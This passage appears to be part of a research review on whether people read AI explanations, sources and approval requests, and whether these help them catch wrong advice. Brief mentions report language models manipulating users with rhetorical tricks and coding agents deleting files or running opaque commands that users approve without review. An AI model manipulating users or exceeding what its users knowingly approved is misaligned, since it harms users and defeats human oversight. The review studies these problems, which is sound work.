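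The study is much better evidence of the problem than of the remedy, because it analysed conversations and did not compare ways of checking. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) reports that 244 consultants took part, so the 72 who challenged the model may not have been typical. The education writer Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may have had no correct answer. If it had none, standing by a recommendation was not necessarily a fault, and a model that changed its recommendation whenever challenged would be no more useful.

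### Time, dislike and uneven benefits

The extra work takes time. In Spillner and colleagues' study, the two-step workflow added 2.6 minutes on average, or about ten seconds per student record. For a loan officer who handles 100 applications a day, a 30-second wait per application would add 50 minutes.

Many users also dislike having to think harder. When the AI was wrong, Buçinca and colleagues' participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that an analysis of more than 100 studies found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. Users who can choose their software may abandon a tool that demands this effort.

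The benefits may go mostly to people who need them least. Buçinca and colleagues split participants by how much they enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy such thought more. Among the others, the share went from 3% to 6%, not a significant change.

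Prompting people to reflect doesn't reliably make them more accurate either. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six kinds of support for diabetes meal planning. Showing the AI's confidence significantly improved accuracy, but asking users questions about the AI's suggestion or requesting their own feedback did not. This counts against the view that disclosure matters less than workflow. With only 18 people per design, though, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the questions.

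The usual reply to these objections is to demand effort from people only when it is likely to help. Buçinca and colleagues would reserve forcing for the small fraction of cases in which it should substantially improve the decision, and Spillner and colleagues suggest using the two-step workflow only when confidence is low. Miller adds that people may accept more effort if they can choose which options to explore. Kornowicz's participants had that choice, but more than a third still left some evidence unopened.

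### What these methods still need from disclosure

People still need good information when the workflow changes. Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs all used the same explanation as the ordinary display, and changed only when or whether people saw it. To check an answer outside the conversation, people need sources or data.

Evaluative AI requires more disclosure than an ordinary recommendation, because the system must have evidence available even for options it rates as unlikely. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), a software tool for skin-cancer images, generates evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. Miller accepts that the approach is still a form of explainable AI and would use existing techniques such as feature attribution. Evaluative AI therefore has the same faults as those techniques, including evidence that favours the wrong answer, as happened with the expensive house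 in Le and colleagues' experiment.

Routing depends entirely on the AI's confidence figures. A threshold of 90 would have let through every answer that GPT-5.6-sol gave in Sánchez's test, right or wrong.

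## Do people read what is disclosed, and do they trust it?

When researchers ask people whether they want explanations from AI systems, most say yes. Drzyzga (2026), in *Human and Artificial Intelligence*, asked 179 students on online degree programmes to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they cared about twelve features of AI systems that make personal recommendations. Six features concerned explanation and six concerned control. An explanation of which criteria led to a result got the highest median, 5. Ten other features got a median of 4, including a percentage showing how well a result fits the user. The remaining feature, a result that matches the student's own view of themselves, got a median of 3.

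The paper is from a 2023 conference, but its main weakness is that the universities were still planning the system, so students could say they wanted explanations without having to spend time reading them. Opinions also varied widely around the medians. If nearly every feature gets a 4, a designer can't tell from the ratings which one people would use.

### A study that assumed people would read

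Spillner, Ringe and colleagues set out to compare ways of presenting explanations and assumed that participants would read them. Many evidently didn't, so the researchers used the data instead to examine when people pay attention to an explanation and when they change their answer (*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 2025).

The 283 online participants did the same task as in the team's workflow experiment, predicting from students' records who would graduate. All answered before and after seeing the AI's prediction. One group of 72 saw only the prediction. The others also saw which facts had counted most towards it, shown as a bar chart, written text or coloured highlighting in the student's record.

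Half of all final decisions took less than 5.9 seconds. The mean was 13.2 seconds because some people took several minutes. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice.

In the second round of the study, the researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the answer that contradicted both the AI and the student's record. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The test was harsh because the record was the easiest of the set, and every participant tested had already answered it correctly and then seen the AI agree. The researchers later decided they had hidden the instruction too well.

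People took 54% as long to make their final decision when the AI's prediction matched their first answer as when it didn't. They also took longer if they had needed more time for their first answer, perhaps because they were less sure of it. The type of explanation also affected how long they took.

| Explanation | Time on final decision, compared with no explanation | Odds of switching to the AI's answer, compared with no explanation |
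|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 1.9 times | 1.5 times (not significant) |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times | 4.9 times |
| Text | 4.0 times | 6.5 times |

Text takes longer to read than a few coloured cells, so the extra time doesn't prove that people thought harder. The odds in the last column are also very imprecise, and are for people with no experience of AI. The text had much less effect on people with experience.

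When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched in 48% of cases where the AI was right and 34% where it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference. Participants who had no experience of AI and saw the text could barely tell the difference, switching in 76.7% of cases where the AI was right and 73.3% where it was wrong. When the AI agreed with their first answer, participants changed it less than 1% of the time.

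### Opening the sources

Participants in a paid study have little reason to care whether an imaginary student gets help, but browsing records show what people do with their own questions. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used data from 900 American adults who had agreed to let an app track their browsing in March 2025. In April, the researchers repeated all 68,879 Google searches the participants had made, and 18% produced an AI summary.

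| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% of visits | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Google tends to show summaries for full questions, which may be the searches least likely to need a click. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) therefore reanalysed the data, adjusting for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits. People were still less likely to click a search result and more likely to stop browsing when there was a summary. The researchers caution that such data cannot prove the summaries caused the difference.

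The true share is probably a little higher than 1%, but it is unlikely to be large. Pew counted only the first three sources in each summary, and a phone may show none until the user taps for more. Some pages may also have gained or lost a summary between March and April.

People don't open many sources even when their task is to judge an answer. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to assess the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. Students engaged most with ChatGPT's references, but even those had a hover rate of only about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Students' satisfaction still averaged above 4 out of 5 for most of the chatbots. With only 12 students, the exact rates mean little, and some students may already have known the answers.

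Spillner and colleagues suspect, from their own use of language models, that people often notice a source without taking in what it says. If so, users are relying on a poor signal of accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models and found no clear correlation between how often they cited sources and how often they were right. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its responses, the second-highest rate, but ranked fifth for accuracy at 85.0%. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often but ranked third for accuracy at 93.7%. Six models are too few to rule out a modest correlation, but readers can't judge an answer by whether it cites sources.

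### Approving what an agent does

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests.

Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing most requests with an automatic check, and a high approval rate proves little by itself because most commands are harmless. The comparison with plans is more informative, because users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. So they do read and object to some of what the agent shows them, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a command or because they care more about the direction of the work.

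Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent on a coding task. Partway through, the company changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen at least 50 requests. That looks like fatigue, although testers who got through 50 requests may also have been quicker to approve from the start.

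Developers report similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing code can miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Knowing about the danger evidently doesn't make people read the requests, though heavy users may hear about more incidents.

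Users sometimes fail to review agents' actions properly, partly because the approval requests are too frequent or uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble involving agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request might say "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code that file contains, and even a developer who read it carefully could not tell what that code would do.

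Some users check an agent's work in other ways, by interrupting or correcting it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development* describes usage data from early 2026 in which the share of sessions with fully automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to over 40% among experienced ones. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. In the real coding sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), users corrected or objected to Claude Code's work after about 46% of their prompts, usually once it had finished. Correcting the agent afterwards works well for a badly written function, which it can rewrite, but comes too late to stop it from deleting a database.

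### Doctors who stopped opening the tool

An explanation also can't help someone who never opens the program. A trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department for four weeks. Doctors in one unit could consult SHAKED, an advice system built on several language models. Yesil (2026) reports in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* that their use fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

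Doctors also used the system less as their shifts went on. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on duty (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). A doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance four hours later.

Bad advice probably doesn't explain why doctors used the system less, since expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Yesil attributes the drop late in shifts to fatigue, which is plausible but hard to establish from the timing alone. Doctors may see different patients late in a shift, or spend more of their time finishing cases they have already worked out. The decline over four weeks may have a separate cause, such as the novelty wearing off. Doctors' odds of using the system were also about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they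 had learned when it was worth using.

### What makes people say they trust a system

People who do look at explanations tend to report more trust. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professionals who analyse overnight sleep recordings to mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that help doctors diagnose sleep disorders. They did this in three ways: by hand, with an AI that only suggested where the arousals were, and with an AI that also showed its confidence, its threshold for marking an arousal and the signals that had influenced it.

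On a scale from 1 to 10, the eight participants rated their trust in the AI at 7.3 without the explanations and 8.8 with them. Their confidence in their own manual work averaged 8.4, slightly below their trust in the AI with explanations. All eight said they fully understood the explanations and found them helpful for checking the AI's suggestions.

These are averages of eight ratings, so if one person changed their score by four points, the average would move by half a point. The study also can't show which part of the display raised trust, because participants saw the confidence scores and the explanations together. The instructions required them to engage with the explanations. Sessions with explanations took about twice as long. When the AI helped from the start, the median was 36 minutes with explanations and 18 without. Staff in a busy sleep laboratory might not have that much time.

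One participant clearly trusted the AI too much. This person said that the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly and that no other sleep system could match it, but only 62% of its marks were right when judged against the clinical annotations used to train it. The participant already marked too many arousals when working alone and, with the AI's help, marked 311 where the annotations had 160. The 62% is uncertain because experts agree poorly about what counts as an arousal, but it is still far below 95%.

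Yet in one session, the same participant looked only at the places the AI had flagged, accepted nearly all of them, and got a more accurate total than anyone else. The AI happened to do well on that recording, but the participant had no good way of knowing that it would.

### When skipping is sensible

On the cost-benefit account, skipping an explanation can be reasonable, because reading it may waste time when the answer is easy to judge or little depends on the answer.

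The participants who predicted students' results had a good reason to read less when the AI agreed with them. Their first answers were right 65.5% of the time, and the AI was right 73% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, an answer they shared with the AI would be right about 84% of the time. When they disagreed, the AI would be right only about 59% of the time, so they had much more to gain from reading closely.

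Quick decisions weren't worse, either. Final answers given in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% of those that took more than 20 seconds. People probably spent longer on the harder records, so this doesn't mean that reading was useless. Skipping it also had a downside because, on the same assumption, the person and the AI would make the same mistake in about 9% of all cases, and their agreement discourages anyone from looking again.

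Whether a disclosure is worth reading depends on the stakes as much as on the chance of error. A reader can safely ignore the sources for an actor's age but should open one for the dose of a medicine. Permission requests are harder to judge because the danger is rare but large. Suppose one request in 10,000 would cause €5,000 of damage if approved. Reading each request is then worth up to 50 cents on average, compared with about 17 cents for ten seconds of a developer's time at €60 an hour. If a backup limits the damage to €100, reading is worth at most one cent, so skipping it is better.

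This suggests that making actions reversible can help more than asking people to pay attention. Many developers seem to agree. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the responses were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

Researchers can't tell good judgement from neglect just by measuring how often people skip what is disclosed. People who skip sensibly will read more when an error is likelier or would do more harm, while people who have stopped paying attention will read equally little in every case. Researchers therefore need to know how likely an error was in each case, how much was at stake and how long the person looked. Pew Research Center's browsing data don't include whether the summary was correct or how much the answer mattered to the person searching.

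Planted errors give a more direct test. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends showing reviewers materially wrong proposals and blocking them before they take effect. It also recommends recording how long each approval takes and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, to find out whether human approval is more than a formality. Anthropic's experiment was a test of this kind, and approving a clearly dangerous command hardly seems sensible. But the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own projects at risk, so the same test on developers' real work would be more convincing.

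Researchers could also require users to open the explanation in a random tenth of cases and compare those decisions with the rest. If the decisions were equally good, people would have lost little by skipping the explanation. In the emergency department, researchers could similarly prompt doctors to open the system at random times late in a shift and check whether their patients did better.

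## Do explanations help people tell right advice from wrong?

An explanation is useful only if it leads people to a better decision than the AI's answer alone would. Haag's meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles gives the broadest estimate of this difference. People who had AI advice with explanations outperformed people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but they outperformed people who had AI advice without explanations by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16).

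A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. If it is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 is a gain of about five points in accuracy, and 0.09 is a gain of just under one. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations would beat about 70% of people working alone, but only 54% of people who saw the same advice without explanations. If explanations made no difference, that 54% would be 50%.

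The true benefit may be even smaller. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as flawed randomisation or selective reporting. The advantage of explanations over advice alone was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in studies with some concerns, and 0.05 in low-risk studies. The interval for the low-risk studies runs from −0.04 to 0.14, which is compatible with no benefit.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. The advantage was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the last two estimates are so imprecise that a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Haag selected studies of these three types, so the results provide little evidence about written rationales.

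An average near zero can also occur when explanations improve accuracy where the AI is right and reduce it where the AI is wrong, so that the two effects cancel out. Haag measures overall accuracy, which would look the same if everyone had ignored the explanations. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong.

### Lay people and doctors diagnosing skin conditions

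A large study of skin diagnosis tested this with two groups that had very different levels of knowledge. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026, and *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version, gives the detailed results. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles in 12 photographs were melanomas or harmless, with and without an AI that was right about 10 of the 12. Everyone who used the AI saw its prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map, similar images or a rationale written by a language model.

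| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The rationale produced both the biggest gain and the biggest loss. Compared with showing only the prediction and confidence, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. It did better overall because the AI was usually right, although the overall differences between the four displays were not statistically significant. If the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time, the same two effects would have made the rationale worse than no explanation.

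One photograph showed an irregular but harmless mole that the AI had classified as a melanoma. The AI's rationale was that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a real warning sign of melanoma and was partly visible in the photograph. A lay reader who checked the rationale against the photograph would have found that it fit and become more confident in the wrong answer.

Poor rationales also persuaded people. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, people gained about 12 points more from low-rated rationales than from low-rated heat maps. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a university news article about the study, that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

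In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task. They saw photographs of skin conditions, without any patient history, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points with help from an AI that was right in about 79% of cases. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it.

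Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu explains that experts can test an explanation against what they know, whereas people with less experience may take it as evidence that the AI is right.

The physicians resisted wrong advice better than the lay people by this measure, but they also had much less accuracy to lose. Someone who is right about 11.5% of cases alone can lose at most 11.5 percentage points on cases of that difficulty. If a physician replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis, accuracy stays the same even though the AI misled them. The physicians were also cautious about good advice. Their first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time when they used an AI that was right nearly 80% of the time, although they often listed the correct condition second or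 third.

The researchers also gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. They classified people as deferential if they never got a case right when the AI was wrong, and more students than physicians fell into this group. But each person saw only two or three such cases, and at 11.5% accuracy, about three quarters of physicians would miss all of them even without any influence from the AI. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence that expertise helps than it first appears.

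Rationales were the least useful display for physicians. They improved first diagnoses by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the AI's prediction and confidence alone, though chance could explain the difference. Their one clear benefit was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did without AI.

### Explanations of right and wrong medical advice

Medical students fall between lay people and practising doctors in training, and explanations affected them much as they affected lay people. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested 257 students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student worked through 15 cases with five possible medicines, only one of them correct. They divided 100 points among the medicines by how likely each seemed to be correct, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of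 the time, and could divide the points again. Half the students also saw GPT-4o's explanations. The payment rules rewarded honest estimates.

The reasons raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Weighting each effect by how often it occurred gives the overall gain:

0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points

Another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, puts the two effects at 4.3 and 4.6 points for the same 3,855 decisions. That would reduce the overall gain to 1.9 points. The direction is the same in both versions, but the sizes evidently depend on the analysis.

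Students revised their estimates further when advice came with an explanation, and this effect was nearly three times as large for wrong advice as for right advice. The difference may be partly because students already favoured many of the right answers and had less room to move towards them. Explanations also made students more certain of their final answers when the advice was wrong.

Showing the students how confident the AI was did not prevent explanations from misleading them. Some saw a single recommendation, while others saw the AI's top two options with probabilities, such as 70% for one medicine and 30% for another. When the AI was wrong, an explanation lowered performance by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and by 6.6 points with the probabilities. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a figure like 70% leaves readers in some doubt, which a convincing explanation then removes.

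*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 less experienced students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced their accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

The accuracy of the explanation matters separately from the accuracy of the advice. In *Fool Me Once* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with four versions of an AI system. Explanations helped when they were as good or bad as the advice, since a faulty explanation can lead the reader to doubt a faulty diagnosis. They did harm when a correct diagnosis came with a bad explanation, or a wrong diagnosis with a good one. A wrong diagnosis can come with a good explanation because an AI can describe every shadow on an X-ray correctly and still name the wrong disease. In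 Spitzer and colleagues' trial, faulty explanations did not help radiologists as they had helped readers in *Fool Me Once*.

These results create a problem for developers, because making a language model's rationales more accurate will help readers accept its right answers but will also remove some of the obvious mistakes that would have alerted them to its wrong ones.

### Persuasive wording

Rationales may mislead people because language models write too persuasively. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people, who predicted either whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a class. GPT-4o supplied a prediction alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive rationale. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

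Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. Even a neutral rationale made people follow the AI significantly more often than no rationale did. Extreme persuasion did not increase this further, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. In an exploratory analysis, rationales increased acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones.

The share of people who did better than the AI was 30% with the prediction alone and 31% with neutral rationales, but 23% and 24% with the two persuasive styles. These differences could be due to chance. Extreme persuasion also slowed people down, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared.

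A field experiment also found that written reasons made people rely on AI more without strengthening their own judgement. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 real early-stage innovations, either alone, with AI recommendations, or with recommendations and written reasons. The reasons may have led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional ideas with high potential. Such errors are hard to discover outside an experiment, because nobody sees how a rejected idea would have turned out.

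### Knowledge that only the person has

Reasons are also supposed to help people use knowledge the AI lacks, such as a loan officer's knowledge that an applicant is about to start a better-paid job. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested a similar situation with 752 online participants.

Participants acted as hiring managers. They studied ten past decisions and then judged 40 new candidates, first alone and then with a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either education or experience. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have this rating. One group saw only the recommendation, another also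 saw a short version of the AI's reasoning, and a third also saw a long version.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, person knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Everyone benefited from the extra rating, but people who saw the AI's reasoning benefited significantly less. They had already given their own answer and knew that the AI lacked the most important fact, yet seeing its reasoning led them to agree with it more often. Shortening the reasoning made little difference.

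The loss was only two to three points, and part of it may come from the first 20 candidates. The AI was better than people at that stage, so reasoning that encouraged them to follow it probably raised their accuracy and left less room for improvement. The higher agreement with the AI in the second stage is harder to explain this way.

The experiment also didn't test the most useful thing a reason can do for the loan officer, which is to show that the AI doesn't know about the new job. Participants in every group already knew what information the AI lacked. The AI's reasoning might have helped them if they had needed it to find this out.

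### Visual puzzles and verbal logic

The results so far suggest that rationales mostly make people more likely to agree with advice, whether it is right or wrong. Experiments in *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) include an exception.

The first experiment used visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing. The 27 students chose an answer alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either a heat map or a written rationale. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, but did not improve further after the explanation, when it was 48.8%. The explanation raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a scale from 1 to 5, which the AI's answer alone had not done.

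In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 solved ten puzzles each. In the third, 80 students in groups of 20 answered ten verbal logic questions each from the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on six questions out of ten in both experiments. The table shows the most relevant groups.

| Task and display | Agreement with correct advice | Error recovery | Accuracy |
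|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: written rationale | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles: probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: prediction alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: rationale by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic: probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic: rationale by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, rationales did not help. Students who saw only the AI's prediction were right 53.5% of the time, which is not significantly different from either group in the table. Each group had 20 students who each saw four wrong predictions, making 80 chances to correct the AI. Students with rationales corrected 13 of these errors, and those with probabilities corrected 30. With groups this small, the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = .055).

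The two groups also saw advice from different AI systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the rationales and their accompanying predictions, while DCNet, a network trained on this type of puzzle, supplied the probabilities. The researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group so that each system would be right six times out of ten. If DCNet's mistakes were easier to spot, students would have corrected more of them regardless of how the advice was displayed.

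The comparison is cleaner on the logic questions because a single model supplied all the predictions. Language-model rationales raised students' accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's 60%. They also improved both agreement and recovery, so students became better at telling right advice from wrong.

*The Persuasion Paradox* originally concluded that fluent explanations make people more confident and reliant without reliably improving their accuracy. It also called ratings of trust and clarity poor predictors of performance, although in both tasks, of the displays people rated, the most trusted one also produced the highest accuracy. The revised version, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, is more cautious and fits the data better. It reports that the advantage of probabilities on the puzzles was not statistically significant, and concludes that no form of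 support was consistently best.

### Why the results differ

Four of these experiments allow a rough comparison of what a written rationale did to the share of right answers.

| Task | Compared with | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging moles (lay people) | Prediction and confidence | +4.8 points | −6.5 points |
| Choosing medicines (medical students) | Advice without reasons | +6.3 | −4.9 |
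| Visual puzzles (students) | Prediction and probabilities | +8.4 | −21.3 |
| Verbal logic (students) | Prediction alone | +26.7 | +20.0 |

Rationales made people more likely to accept right advice in all four tasks. They also helped people correct wrong advice, but only on verbal logic, and any good account of the differences between tasks has to explain why.

**Expertise.** The dermatology study suggests that people who know the subject can reject a bad rationale, but other results fit this less well. Among Khanna and colleagues' students, the most able who were also unsure of themselves gained only 3.6 points from explanations and lost 12.4 when the AI was wrong. Less able but overconfident students gained the most, at 9.9 points. This may be because able students have more right answers for a bad explanation to overturn.

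Experienced professionals also follow some wrong advice. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial followed roughly three in ten wrong diagnoses. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on screening innovations, found that AI rationales influenced evaluators' subjective ratings at every level of expertise.

Experts can also benefit from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone. The gain was statistically significant, but 20 of them did worse with explanations. Each dermatologist used both displays, and Haag excluded studies with this design from the meta-analysis because practice with one display can affect results with the next. In any case, expertise can't explain the verbal logic result, since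 those participants were science and engineering students without special training in the test.

Fok favours the explanation that rationales help when readers can check them, which accounts for more of the pattern. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each claim in the rationale with the text. When a rationale bases a prediction of high income on someone's age and job, the reader can confirm the age and job but not that they lead to a high income. Similarly, a lay person could see the mole's lopsided shape but couldn't tell how much it mattered.

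Expertise may help for the same reason, since a doctor already has some of the knowledge needed to check advice. It would then help only where that knowledge covers the question, so a doctor might catch wrong advice about a familiar rash but not about a rare one.

This account doesn't easily explain the visual puzzles, where people could also see the shapes. But to check a sentence about nine panels, people have to translate it back into shapes, which may take nearly as much work as solving the puzzle. Written directions probably failed in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes for a similar reason.

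How much an explanation helps must also depend on its content, not only on whether people can check it. The human experts' rationales dealt with the same logic questions in the same language, but they raised accuracy by only seven points, compared with 24 for the language model's.

The difference may come from how many answers the explanations covered. The researchers asked the model to comment on all four options for each logic question, but to justify only its chosen answer for the puzzles. A student who doubted the AI's choice on a logic question therefore had some reasoning about the correct option. This resembles Miller's proposal to show evidence about several options, which helped people judge house prices in Le and colleagues' experiment. Having that reasoning would also explain why recovery rose so much, since students had to find the right answer to correct the AI.

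Cohen and colleagues suggest that written rationales suit verbal problems better than visual ones. This may partly explain why explanations help in some studies and not others, but most of the failures were not on visual tasks. The hiring and income tasks used short written facts or ratings, and evaluators of innovations judge proposals. Verbal logic doesn't guarantee success either. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson with the same kind of law-school questions, in which people with a language model's help still scored 4% below the model alone. Visual explanations worked well in large mazes, where a drawn path crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong. Whether the explanation makes an error easy to see seems to matter more than whether the task involves words or pictures.

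The same display can look impressive or useless, depending on what the comparison group saw. Most of Haag's 0.52 comes from the AI's advice, and only a little from the explanations. The comparison without explanations also combines studies that showed only a prediction with studies that added a confidence figure. An explanation should look less useful beside a well-calibrated figure, because people can already use the figure to judge which answers to doubt.

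This doesn't explain the verbal logic result. Rationales there beat the probability display by 25.5 points, slightly more than they beat the bare prediction. The probabilities were a poor guide because the model often gave very high ones to wrong answers. Explanations and probabilities can also interact. For the students in Khanna and colleagues' study, explanations did more harm alongside probabilities than with a single recommendation. Comparing each separately with a bare prediction would not have revealed this.

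### An experiment that could separate the causes

No existing experiment separates these causes, because the task, the model, the number of options explained and the quality of the probabilities all changed between the logic questions and the puzzles.

A better test would use the same questions and the same AI answers for everyone. Suppose doctors and lay people choose medicines in cases where a short passage from a treatment guideline settles the answer. Everyone answers once before seeing any advice. They then all see the AI's recommendation, and half of each group also see the passage. Within each half, some people get no rationale, some get a rationale for the AI's choice, and some get one that covers every option. Half of each of these smaller groups also see a calibrated confidence figure.

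The main question would be when a rationale helps people recover from errors. If it helps doctors whether or not they see the passage, but helps lay people only when they see it, expertise probably works by letting people check what they read. If a rationale doesn't help lay people even when they see the passage, being able to check isn't enough without training. If only rationales that cover every option help, their content makes the difference. And if rationales help only people who don't see a confidence figure, a good figure could replace them.

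The effect of task type needs a second test that presents the same logic problem in two forms. A puzzle about who sits next to whom can be given as a paragraph or a seating plan, and the AI can explain its answer in words or by drawing on the plan. If explanations work best when they match the form of the problem, words should help more with the paragraph and drawings more with the plan. If drawings don't help with the plan either, the need to translate words into pictures isn't the only reason explanations don't help with visual problems.

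Such an experiment would have to be much larger than most so far. Reliably detecting a rise in error recovery from 30% to 40% takes about 350 decisions on wrong advice in each group, compared with the 80 in Cohen and colleagues' groups. If each person sees four wrong recommendations, each group needs at least 88 people. It needs more if some people are generally more sceptical than others, because one person's decisions then tend to resemble each other.

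## Can people find an AI agent's mistakes from its record?

When an AI agent has worked through forty steps, a person checking its work has to look for mistakes in all of them, rather than check a single answer as they would with a piece of advice. The final answer may still look fine even if one of the steps is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how well people find such mistakes.

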